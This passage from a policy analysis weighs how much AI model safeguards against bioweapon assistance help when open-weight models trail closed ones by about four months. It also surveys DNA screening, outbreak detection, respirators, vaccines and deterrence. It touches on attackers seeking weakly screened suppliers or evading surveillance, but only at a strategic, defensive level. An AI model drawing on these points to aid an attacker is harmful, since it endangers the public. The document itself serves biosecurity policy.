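If the lag in biology resembles the lag in general ability, the sceptics are right that one company's safeguard only briefly delays an attacker who is willing to wait. Over four months, an attrition rate of 0.5 a year would remove only about 8% of the attackers who appear, compared with 37% over two years. Using Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from open release, a four-month delay would save about 33,000 lives if no attacker waited, but about 2,600 at that attrition rate if defences stayed the same.

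The theoretical limit of 33,000 is also relevant in practice, because many people who might attempt an attack have no plan to wait for a particular model. They may act on a grievance that fades or, like the Rajneeshees, face a deadline. A safeguard that holds for four months can stop these people altogether, and can do so again each time a new capability appears, as long as developers protect each new model from the day of its release.

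A short wait weakens the argument for adopting safeguards later more than the argument for adopting them now. Anyone who wants evidence before acting has to collect it, publish it and persuade a developer or a government, all before an open-weight model matches the best closed one. The Active Site trial took six months to publish its results, which is longer than Epoch's average lag between closed and open-weight models. If the trial had found a large effect, models with similar general ability to those it tested would already have been available to download.

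This argument fails even though a biological attack is slow. An attacker who spent two years preparing would give defenders more time to build defences, but developers could still keep the capability from attackers only for the four months before the open release.

A wait of several years would strengthen the case for safeguards, because far more attackers would drop out and a government could start a large project after the first warning and still finish before the capability spread. With a wait of months, the case depends much more on work already under way. A closed developer can refuse to help an attacker today, but open-weight developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon largely determine how long the attacker must wait, because they decide what their models learn about biology and whether to publish the weights.

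## Whether defences improve in the time gained

An attacker willing to outwait a safeguard loses nothing by waiting unless an attack becomes harder or less deadly in the meantime. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so defenders have little time to prepare for each new capability. Some defences made real progress in 2025 and 2026, but most take years to build, and governments sometimes weakened them.

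### Screening of DNA orders

Biology laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and some make their own with benchtop machines. Screening means checking that the customer is a genuine researcher and comparing the order with lists of dangerous sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. Screening also covers designs from specialised biological tools. Only 3% of these tools had their own safeguards in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

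On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesis machines, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the previous framework, from 2024, relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

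The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories and companies, and a later president can change it. NIST's work also depends on money that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but worried about NIST's funding and short deadlines (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*).

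Only Congress can extend the rules to every American supplier. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would require screening, but neither had become law by mid-November. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the bills and pass them as one early in 2027, with binding rules to follow within a year. On that timetable, the rules might not arrive until early 2028. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market, and the chief executives of the leading AI companies backed an approach to screening in June, as Guerra (2026) notes in *Newly created viruses are a warning*.

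Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. American rules could have some effect abroad before other governments act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

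Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics, has set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to make it hard for attackers to tell which suppliers screen poorly. This uncertainty is particularly useful against patient attackers, who have time to look for a weak supplier but risk being reported to the authorities each time they guess wrong.

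Screening also needs constant updating. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough once new organisms become fairly easy to design, and that work to extend the lists could quickly fall behind. A system that is adequate in 2027 may therefore be inadequate in 2030, when a patient attacker is ready to order DNA. One remedy is to screen for what a sequence does as well as what it resembles.

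### Early detection

Early detection saves lives because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about one-eleventh the size it would have been when found later. Health authorities can then isolate patients and trace contacts while the numbers are still manageable.

The UK Health Security Agency's mSCAPE programme already sequences samples in much the way Esvelt proposed. It was not designed to find viruses made with AI, but Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes the approach as relevant.

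Most countries are some way from having such a system everywhere. The Belfer Center describes outbreak detection as too reactive because health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that existing monitoring failed. A government can start a pilot within months, but a national system needs sampling sites, laboratories and permanent staff, and it detects little until it covers a good share of the population.

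### Respirators and indoor air

Respirators are probably the quickest defence to put in place, because manufacturers already sell them. Fifty million reusable respirators at an assumed $30 each would cost $1.5 billion. But buying them in time is difficult. In March 2020 the American stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought the country would need in a year of severe pandemic, and by then other countries wanted masks too.

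Cleaning indoor air takes longer. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard in 2023 for reducing airborne infection in buildings. But owners still have to install the equipment, and they usually replace ventilation only when they renovate. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, observe that physical defences do not improve as fast as computer chips, while AI tools for biology might.

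### Vaccines and drugs

Regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even then, an outbreak could spread for more than three months before the first doses were available, and manufacturing enough for everyone would take longer.

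CEPI's work made some progress in 2026, when it funded fast-track development of a vaccine against an Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The United States moved in the opposite direction on mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest to design for a new virus. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

AI could speed up the early stages of developing a drug. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, which is an important step (Owens, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) calls for at least as much attention to such uses as to the dangers. But faster design does little to speed up clinical trials or factory construction, which take much of the time.

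### Which defences stop which attackers

RAND published an analysis in August 2026 that matches defences to attackers. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, wrote the article on new viruses cited above. The analysis proposes nine layers of defence in four classes: limiting access to dangerous information, limiting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attackers. It also sorts attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose science is nearly as advanced as America's.

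ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports a trade-off as its main finding. Lone attackers with little training are the easiest to block, because they depend on information and materials that others control. A state programme has its own scientists and suppliers, so other countries mostly have to deter it. Ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt. Chan and colleagues add insiders, who can bypass the checks on customers and users because they are already authorised to do the work.

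| Attacker | Blocking access | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker with little training | often effective | uncertain |
| Ideologically driven group | fairly effective | weak |
| Insider at a laboratory | weak | depends on fear of being identified |
| State programme | weak | the main defence |

The entries on deterring insiders and lone attackers are inferences, because people in both groups vary widely in what they have to lose.

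A government can deter attackers by threatening punishment, which requires it to find out who was responsible, or by convincing them that an attack would achieve little. Guerra argues that early warning and forensic work would support the threat of punishment, and that rapid responses to natural outbreaks would make an attack look futile. The responses have to be public, because a defence can only deter attackers who know about it.

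Better defences may deter patient attackers in particular. Someone who waits three years can watch hospitals prepare and governments contain outbreaks, and may decide a biological attack is no longer worth the trouble. People determined to cause mass death may try anyway. Deterrence also restrains the use of weapons more than their development. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war, but it kept developing them, and the 1979 anthrax leak killed dozens of people.

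RAND also proposes that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their reports of odd events, which may mean nothing alone but could together reveal a pattern. A project that lasts for years produces more such events than one that lasts for weeks, so patience could make an attacker easier to detect. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model on a private computer no longer appears in the AI company's records, but still has to obtain materials.

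The RAND analysis covers only events about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse, and is mostly about preventing a release rather than coping with one. Several of its defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and Guerra stresses cooperation with China. The hardest defences would take more than four years to build, about twelve times the open-weight lag.

### How much experts expect from safeguards and screening together

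The best available estimate of the combined effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study. The Institute surveyed 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments as well as the 46 experts. The experts included staff of leading laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Of these experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then repeated the estimate for thirteen possible AI capabilities. These are the experts' median answers to the main questions.

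| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

A comparison of the last two rows with the first shows that the experts expected safeguards and screening together to remove about nine-tenths of the increase that AI causes. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked them to assume two strict conditions, neither of which holds today: that frontier models stay closed and resist misuse, and that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders.

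The forecast question also covered only a single year, so an attack that safeguards merely postponed to 2029 would count as prevented. This is less of a problem for screening, which would still be in force in 2029.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but AI had already done so before the study came out. Luca Righetti, whose model of lone attackers gives similar risks, co-wrote the study, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems. The later survey by Parry and colleagues found that forecasts moved closer together once people saw the results of a laboratory trial and each other's answers. This suggests that the wide disagreement comes partly from missing evidence, which more trials could supply.

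### What four months can achieve

The next table compares the time that several defences need with a wait of four months.

| Defence | Time needed | Number of four-month waits |
|---|---|---|
| US screening for federally funded research | 11 months from announcement to full effect | about 3 |
| US screening for all buyers | about 14 months, on NTI's timetable | 3 to 4 |
| Screening by more than 80% of suppliers | until 2030, by Sentinel Bio's target | at least 9 |
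| First vaccine for a new disease | 11 months for COVID-19, with a goal of 100 days | about 3, or just under 1 |
| Hardest defences in RAND's analysis | more than 4 years | more than 12 |

The vaccine times are measured from an outbreak, and the others from a decision to build the defence. Only CEPI's goal fits within a single wait, and nobody has met it yet.

Suppose the best closed models gain a dangerous capability in December 2026, an open-weight model matches them in April 2027, and an attacker needs two years to prepare after getting the model. Safeguards then delay the attack from December 2028 to April 2029. If all goes to plan, both American screening rules will be in force before either date. RAND's hardest defences would not be ready until after August 2030, too late in both cases. The delay makes a difference only if some defence becomes ready or improves in those four months.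 Defenders get most of their time from the attacker's two years of preparation.

Defences usually improve gradually, so even a short delay helps a little. Suppose they would take ten years of steady work to go from useless to complete. In four months they would get about 3% of the way there. On Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, attackers who would otherwise strike during those four months would kill about 33,000 people. If all of them waited, the improvement in defences would save at most about 1,100 of those lives.

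With a delay of two years, the same steady work would make defences 20% better. The attackers held back would otherwise have killed 200,000 people, so the delay would save about 40,000 lives. A delay six times as long therefore saves 36 times as many lives, because it holds back more attackers and they then face better defences. Building the defences in five years instead of ten would double the number of lives saved by either delay.

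These numbers are for the case where no attacker gives up, so they are close to the least that a delay could achieve with defences improving at this rate. They also show that a four-month delay achieves little if governments do nothing with it, and that a government could gain much more by working faster than by relying on AI companies to delay attackers for another month.

### Whether delay breeds complacency

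Governments have often wasted the time they had to prepare. The United States handed out tens of millions of respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them before COVID-19. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people. COVID-19 appeared about three months later, and most countries were unprepared.

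More recent experience is not much better. The White House issued its screening policy fifteen months after the deadline in the president's order, a delay almost four times as long as the open-weight lag. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat.

A pessimist can go further and argue that delay leads governments to neglect defences. If AI companies appear to have the danger under control, a health minister has less reason to spend money on it. The safeguards might then delay the defences by as much as they delay the attack. A patient attacker would gain from this, because they would have better models and face the same defences.

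AI safeguards may make governments less likely to build other defences, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that governments neglect rare disasters. The American stockpile ran down before there were any AI safeguards. The chief executives of companies that had adopted safeguards still endorsed DNA screening. They have commercial reasons to prefer rules for other industries, but their endorsement makes a screening law more likely. Removing the safeguards would probably not make governments more vigilant until something went wrong, and the first thing to go wrong could be a pandemic.

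Supporters of both kinds of measure reply that safeguards and defences are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. This is true of their timing, because delaying fully patient attackers is worthless unless defences improve in the meantime, and a defence helps only if it is ready before the attack. But each measure also leaves fewer attacks for the other to prevent. If screening already stops half of all attackers, a safeguard that stops half of the remainder prevents 25 attacks in every hundred, instead of the 50 it would prevent without screening.

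Safeguards and defences mostly do not compete for money either, because AI companies pay for filters and governments pay for stockpiles. They do compete for political attention, and filters can also slow the people who build defences. In August, Anthropic withheld protein design from general users of its most capable model, even as it announced what Claude could do in that field. If vetted access does not reach the people who build defences, the safeguard delays their work, which offsets some of the time it gains.

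### Defences worth having without any attacker

Detection, respirators, clean air and vaccines also protect people from natural epidemics, which happen regardless of AI, so a government can justify investing in them without knowing how long attackers would wait. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University regards DNA screening as necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

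Better defences could save many lives. Grilo estimates from past epidemics that, at today's population, epidemics kill the equivalent of about 2.4 million people a year on average. Defences that prevented 1% of those deaths would save 24,000 lives a year, twice the increase in annual deaths that Righetti expects from lone attackers with AI. They would be worth building even if the concerns about AI and biology were all mistaken.

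Other defences, such as DNA screening and the forensic work that identifies an attacker, do not help against a virus that spreads from bats or birds. Their value depends on how many people would attack and when, so the open-weight lag matters more for them. They are also among the cheaper measures, because suppliers can check many orders automatically and nobody has to equip every hospital.

Defences built for natural outbreaks may not be enough against a deliberate one. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an attacker could design a threat to evade surveillance meant for natural diseases or to defeat stockpiled drugs. This favours defences that do not depend on recognising the pathogen, such as respirators and clean air. Stockpiling a single drug or vaccine is riskier, because an attacker who waits can find out what is in the stockpile.
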